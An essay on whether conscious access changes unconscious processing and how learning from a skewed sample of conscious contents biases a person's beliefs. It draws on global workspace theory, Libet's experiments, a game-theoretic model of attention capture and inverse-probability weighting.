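# Whether conscious access changes the rest of the mind, and what follows if its contents are a skewed sample

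## The two claims and what each would need to be true

Only a small part of the information a human mind processes becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control. Philosophers and psychologists call this availability conscious access. Researchers have made two claims about the information that reaches access, which are easy to confuse but need different evidence. The first is that this information changes the processing that stays outside access. The second is that it is a skewed sample of what the mind processed.

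*Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (Drousiotis, Spirakis and Nikoletseas, 2026) describes a student trying to solve a mathematical problem while worrying about an emotionally charged encounter. The problem may matter more for what she is doing, but the worry may be easier to amplify and may push the problem out of consciousness. Something similar could happen over a whole day. If she spoke to a dozen people and eleven of the conversations went well enough, she would hardly think of those again, while the one awkward conversation would come back to her every few minutes until she went to bed.

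The causal claim is that her returning worry changes processing she never notices, so that the next morning a neutral face strikes her as cold before she has thought anything about it. This kind of effect is called feedback. The sampling claim is that her thoughts gave a poor picture of her day, because they dwelt on one of the twelve conversations she saw and heard. Her conscious sample is everything that reached access over the day. It is skewed if some kinds of content make up a larger or smaller share of it than of everything she processed.

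### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. As Phillips explains in *In defense of a distinction*, a state is phenomenally conscious when being in it feels like something, and access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning, action and report. Mathieson (2024) adapts an example of Block's in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*. He is absorbed in typing, looks up, and realises that a leaf-blower has been running outside for some time. Plausibly he experienced the hum all along, but he had no access to it until he looked up.

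Researchers disagree about whether experience ever occurs without access. Block thinks it does. Naccache (2018) disagrees in *Why and how access consciousness can account for phenomenal consciousness*. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose treating access and phenomenal character as two conditions that any conscious state must meet. Phillips replies that nobody can disprove experience without access by redefining the words. The claims about feedback and skew don't depend on resolving this dispute, because both concern access.

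Nearly all the evidence about consciousness concerns access, because it comes from reports, and reports depend on access. Experimenters ask people what they are aware of and train animals to respond. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, mention monkeys that learned to hold a button while they saw a face. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block addresses how to separate the neural basis of experience from the machinery of access that underlies every report of it. Even global workspace theory, on which the brain broadcasts one winning content to many specialised processes, began mainly as an account of access, according to *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness*.

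Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain processes cause consciousness but consciousness causes nothing in turn. One can at least state this view about feeling, but it is awkward to apply to access, which is defined partly in terms of report and control. The open question about access is whether it affects only what a person says and deliberately does, or also processing that the person will never be able to report.

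### What follows if both hold

Together, the claims support only a conditional argument. If accessed content feeds back into later processing, and if that content is a skewed sample, then an agent that learns from it will err in a predictable direction unless something corrects for how the content was selected.

Both provisos could fail. Feedback can be real without producing lasting learning. For example, a glimpsed word may slow the next button press by a fraction of a second and leave no trace a minute later. The student may also correct for the skew. She may know that she broods and discount her gloom accordingly, or processes that never reach access may track the twelve conversations separately and shape her manner the next morning. Deliberate correction is probably harder. *From non-conscious processing to conscious events* (Sklar, Kardosh and Hassin, 2021) proposes that nonconscious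 processes set the priorities for what becomes conscious. If so, the student can notice her worry but not the rule that made it conscious.

Going wrong here means failing to adapt, where adapting is changing behaviour or belief within one's lifetime to better fit one's situation. Biologists use "adaptation" for the products of natural selection, and Fitch and colleagues ask about consciousness in that sense. A trait can be an adaptation in the biological sense without helping a person adapt to her own situation. For example, a habit of dwelling on social trouble might have helped someone's ancestors leave descendants and still give her a false picture of her colleagues. Robert Trivers's proposal that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better relies on this kind of difference.

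One belief at risk is the student's belief that she is bad with people. It is part of her self-model, her representation of her own states, abilities and reasons. A self-model can be inaccurate, and it can affect what she does even when she isn't thinking about it. If she builds it largely from episodes she can recall and think over, a skew in those episodes will carry over into it.

Each claim may be true or false, which gives four combinations.

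| | The conscious sample is fair | The conscious sample is skewed |
|---|---|---|
| **No feedback** | Blocking access to an item leaves later unconscious processing as it was. Reports give a fair picture of the day. | Reports lean one way. Habits and skills still fit the whole of what the person processed. |
| **Feedback** | Blocking access changes later processing. Errors from small samples scatter, and shrink as experience builds up. | Errors lean one way and survive further experience. They move when someone changes which contents get in. |

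A lopsided report is evidence that the contents of access are skewed (the right-hand column), but it doesn't show whether access changes the rest of the mind (the rows). The student may describe a miserable day and still arrive the next morning relaxed, as anyone would be after eleven good conversations. To tell the rows apart, an experimenter has to change what reaches access and then look for a change in something that doesn't depend on report. Similarly, evidence of feedback doesn't show that the sample is skewed. If the student learned from a small but fair sample of her day, she would make some flattering mistakes and some unflattering ones, and they would mostly even out over a few months. Both claims also come in degrees, and either could hold for one kind of content, such as threats, and fail for another.

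### Selection without bias

Some selection is unavoidable. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes the Sperling task, in which people see a brief display of letters. They usually say they saw all of them, but they can name only three to five. If a cue picks out one row after the letters have gone, they can still name three to five, although they did not know beforehand which row would be cued.

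Most of the letters stay out of any one report, but the ones that get in can still be representative. If the experimenter chooses the row at random, the letters people name are an unbiased sample of the display. This is why success on one row is evidence that information about all the rows was still there.

The model that Drousiotis and colleagues build around their student shows how one bottleneck can produce quite different samples. Several contents compete for a single slot. Content *i* has a value for the task, *v*, and receives some amplification, *e*, and its score is the sum, *s* = *v* + *e*. Its chance of getting the slot is

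exp(β*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*s*ⱼ),

where β sets how sharply the competition responds to differences in score. With β close to zero every content has about the same chance, and access is a lottery. With a larger β and equal amplification all round, valuable contents get in more often, and the student does her mathematics. Make the worry cheap enough to amplify and it can win in spite of its lower value. These are results about a model. Which of the three cases resembles a human brain is a matter for experiment.

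In the middle case, the sample is skewed under the definition above because useful content is over-represented, which is what the student needs to finish her problem. It would mislead her only if she used it to answer a different question, such as what usually goes through her head. Whether a sample is biased depends on the question it is used to answer. If she remembered only her morning conversations, her sample of the day would be skewed, but her idea of how people treat her would still be accurate as long as they are as friendly in the afternoon as in the morning.

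To establish skew, researchers therefore need to measure both the thoughts a person reports and what the person processed, whether or not they could report it, and then compare the two by kind of content. Reported thoughts alone are not enough, because someone who reports mostly unpleasant thoughts may have had a mostly unpleasant day.

### Why feedback is hard to show

The awkward conversation was probably more upsetting than the other eleven, which would explain both why the student kept remembering it and why she was wary the next morning. Remembering it might have contributed nothing to her wariness. Awareness and later behaviour would then be correlated only because they share a cause.

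Laboratory work runs into the same difficulty. The basic method, which Dehaene credits to the psychologist Bernard Baars, is to compare pairs of similar events, only one of which is conscious. Often the unconscious one is a masked stimulus, shown so briefly, and so close to a covering pattern, that the viewer does not report seeing it. But masking sharply reduces the strength of the signal as well as awareness of it, as Van den Bussche, Vermeiren and colleagues (2013) point out in *Disentangling conscious and unconscious processing*, so a smaller effect may be due to a weaker signal. Sackur and Dehaene, for instance, found that people could add to a digit, or compare it, at better than chance without seeing it, but could add to it and then compare the result only when they saw it. *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* suggests that this may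 be because the unseen digits supplied too little evidence to get past the first step, rather than because awareness has a special power. Attention could also explain such differences, since people tend to notice what they attend to.

Mathieson distinguishes an action caused by an intention that the person happens to be conscious of from an action caused by the person's consciousness of that intention. He applies this distinction to a well-known review by Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, which collected evidence that conscious thoughts cause behaviour. People who plan exactly when and how they will act are much more likely to do it, sometimes two or three times as likely. Golfers who add mental practice to physical practice improve more than those who do not. These findings show that planning and mental practice are effective, but they don't show whether being conscious of the plan adds anything,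 because the experiments did not vary awareness.

Mathieson favours testing whether the presence of consciousness raises the probability of the behaviour. The ideal experiment on feedback would hold the content, its strength and the person's attention fixed, switch conscious access on or off, and look for a difference in later processing. No design quite does this, but some come close.

One way to test whether conscious access changes the rest of the mind is to keep the stimulus the same and let awareness of it vary. Van den Bussche and colleagues showed students the Dutch word for "red" or "blue", in black, for 40 milliseconds between two masks. The students then responded to the colour of a row of symbols and rated whether they had seen the word. Because 40 milliseconds is near the threshold of visibility, they sometimes saw the word and sometimes didn't. Among the 37 students in the analysis,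 responses were 140 milliseconds slower after a word that clashed with the colour than after one that matched it when the students were certain they had seen the word, and 33 milliseconds slower when they had not seen it.

The strength of the stimulus on the screen cannot explain that gap, but the strength of the brain's response to it might. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015) explains that on signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, the internal response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial. The trials on which a student saw the word may be those on which this response happened to be strong. Van den Bussche and colleagues allow that attention may have wandered on the unseen trials, and that causation may run backwards, if a student who feels an urge to press the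 wrong button works out from it what the word must have been. The effect also concerns only the very next response, which is very different from learning.

A stricter version compares conditions in which people do the task equally well. Morales and colleagues describe an experiment in which people told shapes apart equally well at two timings of a mask but reported awareness at different rates. This is the right comparison, but the rates differed by only about 10 per cent, so any further effect would be hard to detect.

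Another design intervenes directly on the content or the brain. *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* proposes experiments that inhibit or excite particular brain regions. Experimenters can also use simple instructions. In one study that Mathieson cites, people told to imagine themselves using cable television were more likely to subscribe months later. If the instruction is assigned at random, prior interest in television cannot be a hidden common cause of both the imagining and the subscribing. But an instruction to imagine something changes attention and effort as well as what is in mind. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed, and Mathieson suspects that consciousness may be very hard to change on its own.

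The third design studies people with brain injuries. People with blindsight have damage to the first cortical area that visual information reaches, and they say they see nothing in part of their visual field. They can still be very accurate when asked to guess whether an X or an O is there. But Dienes and Seth observe in *Consciousness* that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind part. Patients have the information but don't use it spontaneously, which is roughly what one would expect if access matters for action. The obvious objection is that the damage also weakens vision. One study that Morales and colleagues discuss addressed this by showing a patient faint stimuli on the good side and high-contrast ones on the blind side until performance matched, but it tested only a single rare patient.

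In contrast, patients with damage to the hippocampus and the regions around it can still learn new motor skills, even though they cannot report new experiences afterwards, according to Fitch and colleagues. Some adaptation evidently doesn't need a memory that the person can put into words. However, these patients are awake and aware while they practise, so they have lost access to the memory, but not to the events as they happened.

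## Theories that give conscious access a causal role, and theories that deny it

Global workspace theory, which Baars (1988) proposed in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, is the best-known account of how conscious access could change the processing that stays unconscious. People can take in only about four to six unrelated objects at a glance and follow only one of two demanding conversations at a time, even though the brain has billions of neurons, most of them involved in processing the person never notices. Baars suggested that people gain something valuable in return for such a narrow consciousness.

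### The global workspace

Baars describes the nervous system as a large collection of specialised processors that work in parallel. For example, one works out the grammar of a sentence and another controls a practised movement. Each is fast and reliable at its own task but of little use for anything else. They can reach contradictory results at the same time, and no central executive assigns the tasks.

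Everyday slips suggest what these processors do by themselves. Someone gets up on a holiday and dresses for work, or takes a can opener instead of scissors to cut flowers. The routine runs perfectly in the wrong circumstances. Baars concludes that people need some conscious thought to fit a routine to a changed situation.

He compares the arrangement to an auditorium of experts facing a problem that none of them can solve alone. Each expert uses a jargon that the others only partly follow, and they all share one blackboard. It doesn't have room for every message, and many of the messages contradict each other, so the experts compete to write on it, and some join forces to get a message up. Everyone can read what is on the board, and anyone who understands it can act on it. The message has to go to everyone because nobody knows beforehand who that will be. Experts who knew nothing of each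 other may start to cooperate as a result.

In this analogy, the blackboard is the global workspace, the message is the conscious content, and the experts are the unconscious processors. Baars borrowed the design from Hearsay, a speech recognition program that used it to combine several incomplete sources of knowledge about what a speaker had said. Committees are slow, which Baars accepts because conscious processing is also slow and prone to error. He thinks it is worthwhile despite this when a problem is new and no single processor has a method for solving it.

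On this theory, the workspace exists to provide feedback. If the student's memory of her awkward conversation wins the competition for the workspace, it goes to whatever processors read faces and set her tone of voice, as well as to those that let her talk about it. Some of these processors may then work differently without her noticing.

### Conscious content as a demand to adapt

Baars also claims that the processors receiving conscious content must always adapt to it to some degree. He uses "adaptation" narrowly, to mean learning to represent something well enough to predict it automatically. A person can adapt in this sense without adapting to their situation, for example by learning to expect coldness from colleagues who are in fact friendly.

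On his account, learning goes through three stages. In the first, the learner has no context for the material. A well-known photograph looks like a scatter of black and white patches until someone mentions a Dalmatian in a park. Once the viewer sees the dog, she is in the second stage, where she has a stable context but still has something to find out. In the third, after enough practice, the material becomes predictable and drops out of consciousness. A cyclist stops noticing how she steers and balances, but notices again if a pedal falls off.

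The Dalmatian picture is an example of feedback. The viewer reads the title consciously, but she doesn't have to be thinking of it when she sees the dog. By then the title has changed how her visual system interprets the patches.

These observations fit the theory, but they also fit another possible explanation, in which the brain's processing of a new stimulus produces both the awareness and the learning, and both stop when the processing is done. Consciousness would then fade with practice even if it contributed nothing to the learning.

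If Baars is right about which events become conscious, the conscious sample must also be skewed. It excludes events that are fully predictable or too confusing to interpret, which leaves moderately surprising ones. The student's eleven ordinary conversations would have had little chance of becoming conscious. Chronic pain is a difficult case because it is predictable but stays conscious. Baars replies that pain stays informative because it matters to the person's goals. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since one can say that almost anything that stays in mind matters to the person's goals.

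### The neuronal workspace

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the blackboard idea into a theory about neurons. Dehaene summarises it in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, a recent paper by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues in which defenders of five theories explain their views. The workspace consists of neurons with long axons, spread over the parietal and prefrontal cortex and linked to more specialised areas. When someone attends to a sufficiently strong stimulus, activity in some of these neurons rises abruptly, out of proportion to any change in the stimulus, while neurons that code for other contents fall silent. Dehaene calls this ignition, and researchers have looked for it in brain recordings. The active neurons then hold, amplify and broadcast the information. They also send signals back to the sensory areas it came from, so the theory specifies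 a physical route for feedback.

Dehaene, Sid Kouider and Hakwan Lau distinguish three kinds of computation. C0 is everything the brain does without consciousness. C1 is global availability, in which the workspace selects one piece of information and makes it available across the brain. Philosophers call this access, and Dehaene treats the ability to report a content as only one sign of it. C2 is self-monitoring, a system's ability to represent itself.

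C1 and C2 are separate dimensions. A person can be conscious of a face without thinking about how well she sees it, and a typist can correct a slip without noticing it. When a system has both and its representation of itself enters the workspace, it knows what it does and doesn't know. This combination matters for the report's two claims because a thought like "I am bad with people" would then reach the same processors as a sight or a sound.

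Dehaene means his theory to cover experience as well as access. Victor Lamme and Melanie Boly, two of his rivals in Mudrik and colleagues, disagree. Lamme thinks that signals passing back and forth between visual areas are enough for a visual experience, whether or not the person can report it. Boly defends integrated information theory, according to which an experience is a structure of causes and effects within a system and requires neither attention nor cognition. If either is right, Dehaene is wrong about experience, but he could still be right about what happens to information once it becomes globally available.

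Until recently nobody had a formal criterion for deciding which part of a network is the workspace. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, proposes one. Take a candidate group of neurons with state *z*. The rest of the network sends it activity *u*, and it sends back *y*:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *Az*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ,  *y*ₜ = *Cz*ₜ.

Here *B* describes how the rest of the network drives the candidate, *A* how the candidate's state changes on its own, and *C* how that state affects the rest. An input comes back out with strength *CB* after one step, *CAB* after two, *CA*²*B* after three, and so on. Kanai collects these products in one large matrix and uses it to measure how much the candidate mediates between other parts of the network.

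If *C* is zero, every product is zero and there is no feedback. The candidate workspace would then be epiphenomenal, because it would receive input from elsewhere but change nothing. The products can also be zero when *B* and *C* are both large, if the neurons that receive have no route to the neurons that send. In an artificial network of 64 nodes, Kanai's measure distinguished a planted workspace from pure receivers, pure broadcasters and a densely connected hub. He also applied it to recordings from four macaques, but only to see whether he could estimate it from real data. The measure has not yet shown whether *C* is zero for the contents of human access, and a model fitted to passive recordings could not show this without an intervention.

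### A useful but inaccurate model of attention

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory gives the causal role to a self-model. The brain keeps a rough model of the body, which helps it control the limbs. Graziano proposes that it also keeps a rough model of its own attention, which helps it control where attention goes. *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* (Halligan and Oakley, 2021) describes this schema as an imperfect overview of how attention is distributed.

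The model leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals, so a person who uses it to describe herself reports something that seems to have no physical parts, and calls it awareness. Graziano thinks this description is false but the model behind it is useful. A map of an underground railway similarly helps people change trains even though it gets the distances wrong.

Graziano explains away the idea that experience is non-physical, but he still gives consciousness a causal role, because he thinks the brain's model of its own attention helps guide behaviour. His analogy with the body schema, the model the brain uses to control movement, makes this benefit plausible but doesn't establish it. To establish it, researchers would have to remove the attention schema and see whether control gets worse, as some have since tried with artificial agents.

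### The case that awareness comes afterwards

The brain has to identify a word as "nurse" before a person can become aware that it is "nurse", so the awareness comes too late to help with the identification. Velmans (1991), in *Is Human Information Processing Conscious?*, extends this point to choosing, learning, remembering and planning. He argues that in each case consciousness results from the processing but plays no part in it. When a person speaks, for example, her nervous system may issue ten to fifteen thousand instructions to her muscles in a minute, but she is normally conscious only of what she says.

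Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people hear a different message in each ear and repeat one of them aloud. They can report almost nothing of the other message, but in one of these studies they switched their attention to it on 51 per cent of the trials on which their own name came first, so some process must have recognised the name. In another experiment, listeners had to complete the sentence "She looked ... in her new coat" with "smug" or "cosy" while the other ear received the word "snug". They tended to choose "smug", which sounds like "snug", when the word was just loud enough to hear, and "cosy", which is closer in meaning, when it was quieter.

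Critics such as Holender replied that in many of these studies people's attention may have slipped briefly to the other ear, so that they were conscious of the words for a moment and then forgot them. Velmans grants that this is often hard to rule out, but doubts that it explains the "smug" and "cosy" result. Even if Velmans is right that the brain can analyse meaning without awareness, this shows only that a content can be processed before it is conscious, not what it does once it is conscious.

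Velmans therefore needs an argument about later effects, such as those Neely found in a 1977 experiment. People decided whether a string of letters was a word. Before each string they saw a word, and Neely told them that after "body" they should expect part of a building, such as "door". When the string came a quarter of a second later, the expectation had no effect, and people recognised "heart" about 40 milliseconds faster than normal because of its link with "body". When it came three quarters of a second later, they were faster on the words they expected and about 40 milliseconds slower than normal on "heart". Neely concluded that an automatic process comes first and that a conscious one then adds to it or overrides it.

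Velmans agrees that such tasks need focal attention, the slow and flexible processing that people give to one thing at a time. He thinks focal attention enables people to do the tasks and that awareness is one of its outputs. If the two nearly always occur together, as he also thinks, the experiment can't show which is responsible for people's performance.

Focal attention, though, makes a stimulus available for choice and deliberate response, which is very close to access as philosophers define it. So Velmans removes awareness from the chain of causes and puts something much like access in its place. He even says conscious states are causally effective from the first-person perspective, and that one can't reduce descriptions from that perspective to descriptions of brain processes.

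Halligan and Oakley go further and explicitly deny that either phenomenal or access consciousness has any executive function. In their model, a set of unconscious systems called the central executive structure does all the perceiving, deciding and planning. It also selects some of its results and assembles them into a continuous personal narrative. Awareness is a by-product that accompanies this narrative and affects nothing. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Julian Baggini, who likens it to the noise of a boiling pan, which plays no part in cooking the egg.

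Those who deny that conscious access has a causal role are right that the feeling of having caused an action is poor evidence that one caused it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people feel they willed an action when a thought comes just before it, fits it and has no obvious rival as its cause. People who judge by these clues can feel they caused something they didn't, or cause something without feeling that they did, as Ouija board users do when they move the pointer. But these cases concern how accurately people judge their own agency. A person can be wrong about why she acted even if the thought she had just before still changes what she does next.

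Halligan and Oakley's own model also keeps much of the causal role that they seem to deny. They call the selection of contents for the narrative "internal broadcasting". The narrative forms the basis of autobiographical memory, and the executive also draws on it for what the person tells others, who may then behave differently. On this model, if the student's narrative dwells on the awkward conversation, she will remember that conversation and tell her flatmate about it, and her flatmate's reaction will give her executive something new to process. The selected contents therefore have effects even if, as Halligan and Oakley would say, the narrative is passive throughout. Their model denies a causal role only to the experience that accompanies the narrative.

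Ezequiel Morsella's passive frame theory gives something like conscious access a causal role. Someone carrying a very hot dish to the table has an urge to drop it and an urge to hold on. On Morsella's theory, consciousness puts both urges into a single frame, so that they can jointly influence what the muscles under voluntary control do next. Reflexes such as the narrowing of the pupil don't need this. The frame is passive in that it adds nothing to its contents and doesn't choose between them. Its causal role is smaller than the one Baars proposes for consciousness, because Morsella ties it to voluntary movement and doesn't claim that every unconscious processor receives the contents and learns from them.

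### Libet's clock

Benjamin Libet's experiments, which he reviewed in 1985, are the most famous evidence that consciousness comes too late to cause our actions. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wanted to, and to note where a revolving point on a clock was when they first became aware of the intention to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of activity over the motor areas of the brain. Mathieson reports that the build-up began about 350 milliseconds before people became aware of the intention, and that awareness came about 200 milliseconds before the movement.

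Later experiments found even earlier signs of a coming decision. *Psychological Epiphenomenalism* (Mathieson, 2024) describes one in which researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, up to ten seconds before they were aware of deciding. The predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another team, using electrodes inside the brain, predicted decisions with 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before people were aware of them.

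In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed an alternative explanation, that the readiness potential could result from random drift in motor system activity. In their model, a person with no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another moves when this activity happens to cross a threshold. Researchers compute the readiness potential by lining up many trials at the moment of movement and averaging backwards. Because activity must have been high just before each crossing, the average rises smoothly, even though the brain made no decision when the rise appeared to begin. If this is right, the decision may come much later than Libet thought, perhaps close to the moment when people say they became aware of it. But the model shows only that random drift can produce such a curve, not that awareness of the intention contributes to the movement.

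Even on Libet's own reading, the timing doesn't rule out that conscious intentions help cause actions. Some psychologists have argued that a conscious intention can't cause an action if brain activity came before the intention. Mathieson replies that an intention can have earlier causes and still cause the action, just as a domino knocked over by another can still knock over a third.

He also uses Stockdale's argument that Libet relied on people to report when they became aware of their intention, and that these reports are useful only if the awareness influenced them. An epiphenomenalist can answer that some earlier brain process caused both the awareness and the report. That could be true of a feeling, but it is a strange claim about access, because information that plays no part in producing a report was not available for report.

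For the claim about feedback, the more important limitation is that the experiment ends when the wrist moves. Timing can show that a conscious event came too late to start a process, but it can't rule out later effects. An intention that came too late to affect the movement could still affect what the person learned from it or how she moved next time. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary whether people became aware of the intention, then measure their later learning or movements.

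### Whether the objections reach access

In *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, Mathieson complains that psychologists fail to distinguish three senses in which a mental state can be conscious: experience, access, and a person's introspective awareness of being in the state. An argument against one of these may not apply to the others. David Rosenthal, who explains consciousness by people's awareness of their own states, thinks this awareness has effects, but ones too varied and slight to bring any stable benefit. Someone could accept his view and still think access is indispensable.

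Epiphenomenalists also appeal to the psychologist Ran Hassin's principle that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious ones can. Mathieson accepts the principle for the sake of argument but denies that it supports epiphenomenalism. An experienced driver can change gear without thinking about it, but that doesn't mean she did so in her first lesson. Hassin himself rejects the epiphenomenalist conclusion and suggests studying how conscious and unconscious processes carry out the same function differently.

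The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a more general objection. If the firing of neurons is enough to make an arm go up, a conscious thought seems to play no part in causing the movement. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks that experience is something over and above brain activity. It is much less serious for access, which workspace theories treat as a way brain activity is organised. On that view, access can have effects just as a thermostat can turn on the heating, even though the whole event could be described in terms of metal and electric current.

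Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, try to answer Kim in general terms. They point out that the laws of physics describe how one state follows another without identifying causes. The equation *f* = *ma* holds in both directions, but one can change an object's acceleration by changing the force on it, and usually can't change the force by changing the acceleration. They express this as *a* := *f*/*m*, where ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left. They argue that a description using this sign can include mental causes, while the description without it stays completely physical.

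They then sketch a system with two levels. The lower level consists of neurons and synapses. The higher level consists of the functions that whole networks of neurons compute, together with an index *c* that selects some of these functions and combines them into an equation for the system to satisfy. The extent to which an input *d* fails to satisfy it is an error,

err := *e*_c(*d*),

and a feedback mechanism adjusts the neurons until the error shrinks. When the index changes, the system corrects different neurons. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi compare this selection to attention. They propose that consciousness has its effects indirectly, by changing what the system attends to and so which neurons it adjusts.

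Their proposal is close to the feedback claim and concerns access, since they take no position on how experience feels. It shows that one can describe such an influence without non-physical forces. But their equation for how the index changes contains only the current index and the state of the circuit that sets it. It has no separate term for the influence on attention that they attribute to consciousness and that an epiphenomenalist would dispute. A sceptic could say that the circuit alone produces this effect, and only an experiment could answer that.

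### What plans can show

Mathieson's positive evidence is about implementation intentions, a term from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer. A goal intention has the form "I intend to exercise". An implementation intention adds when, where and how, so that a particular situation will prompt a particular response. In one study Mathieson describes, women strongly intended to examine their breasts in the following month. All of those who also made a specific plan did the examination, compared with 53 per cent of those who did not make one. In another study, 29 per cent of students took 20 minutes of vigorous exercise in the following week. The figure was 39 per cent among students who were told how exercise lowers the risk of heart disease, and 91 per cent among those who were told this and also made a plan. A review of 94 such tests found a medium to large effect.

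Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs had already cited these plans as evidence in their 2011 review. They set phenomenal consciousness aside, so their claim that the evidence for conscious causation is "profound, extensive, adaptive, multifaceted, and empirically strong" is about something like access. They also cite findings that people are more likely to vote after imagining themselves voting, and that they act to avoid regret they expect to feel.

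Mathieson objects that the experiments in the review did not vary awareness, but the same objection applies to his own use of the plans. Everyone who made a plan was conscious of making it, and no group had the same plan without access to it. He fills the gap by defining an access-conscious intention as one whose normal role is enhanced, for instance so that the action becomes more likely. But if access means having more influence, then access increases influence by definition, and the studies aren't needed to show it. They would be informative if researchers identified access in some other way, such as by report, and then compared reportable plans with otherwise identical plans that people could not report. Mathieson knows of no experiment showing that plans acquired unconsciously work just as well, but the lack of such an experiment doesn't show that they work worse.

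Even so, the plans are closer to what the feedback claim describes than most of the evidence in this debate, because a thought that someone could have reported changes how an automatic process responds to a cue days later. According to Gollwitzer, once she has made the plan, she no longer needs to think about it. The situation brings the response to mind, and she starts to act quickly and without another conscious decision.

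## What a skewed sample does to a learner

If a conscious plan can change how someone reacts to a cue days later, other conscious contents might change later reactions too, so it matters which contents become conscious. Workspace theories hold that contents compete for access, but they usually don't specify the rules. Drousiotis and colleagues specify them, so one can work out exactly when a less useful thought will win.

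### How a less useful thought can win

As before, a thought's score is its value plus its amplification, *s* = *v* + *e*, and β is the sharpness of the competition. Amplification might correspond to attention, or to whatever lets a thought into working memory. It takes effort, and some thoughts are easier to amplify than others.

The model treats each thought as a player in a game. If thought *i* has a chance σᵢ of access, a benefit *B*ᵢ from getting in, and a cost *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ) for its amplification, its expected payoff is

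*u*ᵢ = σᵢ*B*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ).

Drousiotis and colleagues use the payoffs to work out where amplification will settle, without supposing that thoughts deliberate. It settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no thought would have a higher payoff with slightly more or less amplification, given how much the others have.

Suppose that only the student's mathematical problem (1) and her worry (2) are competing, and that amplification costs *k*ᵢ*e*ᵢ²/2. If *p* is the problem's chance of access, a little more amplification raises either thought's own chance at the rate β*p*(1 − *p*). At equilibrium this gain, multiplied by the benefit, equals the extra cost *k*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, so

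*e*₁ = β*B*₁*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*₁,  *e*₂ = β*B*₂*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*₂.

The paper uses the word "capture" for an equilibrium in which the less valuable thought has more than half the chance of access. The turning point is *p* = ½, where *p*(1 − *p*) is ¼. Capture therefore requires

(β/4)(*B*₂/*k*₂ − *B*₁/*k*₁) > *v*₁ − *v*₂.

In other words, the worry's lead in amplification has to be larger than the problem's lead in value.

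Suppose both benefits are 1, the problem is worth 0.2 more than the worry, and *k* is 1 for the problem and 0.5 for the worry, which makes the worry half as hard to amplify. The left side is then β/4, and capture begins when β passes 0.8. At β = 2 the worry gains conscious access about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without any amplification.

For costs of this form, Drousiotis and colleagues set each thought's benefit equal to its value instead of giving both thoughts the same benefit. If the values are 1 and 0.8, the worry benefits less from access, and the threshold rises to 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The exact threshold therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has tested. Under the paper's convention, capture also requires the worry to have a large enough cost advantage. With these values, capture cannot occur if the worry's *k* is 0.8 or more.

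Sharper competition between thoughts can select the wrong one, because it also makes amplification more worthwhile, which helps whichever thought is easy to amplify. If amplification were fixed, sharper competition would favour the best thought.

The proof covers a simplified game with one round and fixed values and costs, and the paper contains no data. Nobody has measured β in a brain or the cost of amplifying a worry. Still, the proof shows that a system can keep selecting less useful content even when all its parts work properly.

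Drousiotis and colleagues also prove that no access rule can always give the slot to the highest-scoring thought and still respond smoothly to small changes in the scores. Under such a rule, a thought's chance of getting the slot would have to jump from zero to one as its score passed the highest of the others. Their own rule gives every thought some chance, however low its score, and a learner needs this to correct for the selection.

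### Learning from the thoughts that get in

Psychologists have measured some of the biases in what people notice, but invented numbers show more clearly what a bias does to learning. Suppose that 1,000 things happen to the student in a month and 100 of them are bad. A bad event has a 50 per cent chance of reaching conscious access, and any other event has a 10 per cent chance. She estimates how often things go badly for her by taking the proportion of bad events among those she was conscious of.

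| | Bad events | Other events | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| What reached access | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| What reached access, weighted by the inverse of its chance | 50 × 2 = 100 | 90 × 10 = 900 | 10% |

Her estimate is more than three times too high. Waiting longer would help if her sample were small but fair. Because it is skewed, after ten years she would only be more confident in the wrong number, 36 per cent.

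The last row shows the standard remedy, inverse-probability weighting. An event that had a one in ten chance of getting into the sample counts as ten events, because she probably missed nine others like it. An event that had a one in two chance counts as two. This weighting restores the true proportion. A software agent that learned from its own notes instead of a full log of its actions could use the same remedy.

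To do this, the student needs to know how much more likely bad events are than others to reach her. If she thinks they are twice as likely when they are really five times as likely, her corrected estimate is 25/(25 + 90), or 22 per cent, which is better than 36 per cent but still more than double the true rate of 10 per cent. She can't work out the right factor from the conscious events alone, because she could also see 50 bad events and 90 others if things really did go badly 36 per cent of the time and all events were equally likely to reach her.

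Events that never gain access are a worse problem. Suppose that 300 of the 900 other events are so ordinary that they have no chance of becoming conscious. About 60 of the remaining 600 become conscious, and with the correct weights she counts them as 600. Her estimate is then 100/700, or 14 per cent, instead of 10. Weighting the events she has can't correct this, because none of them represents the missing 300.

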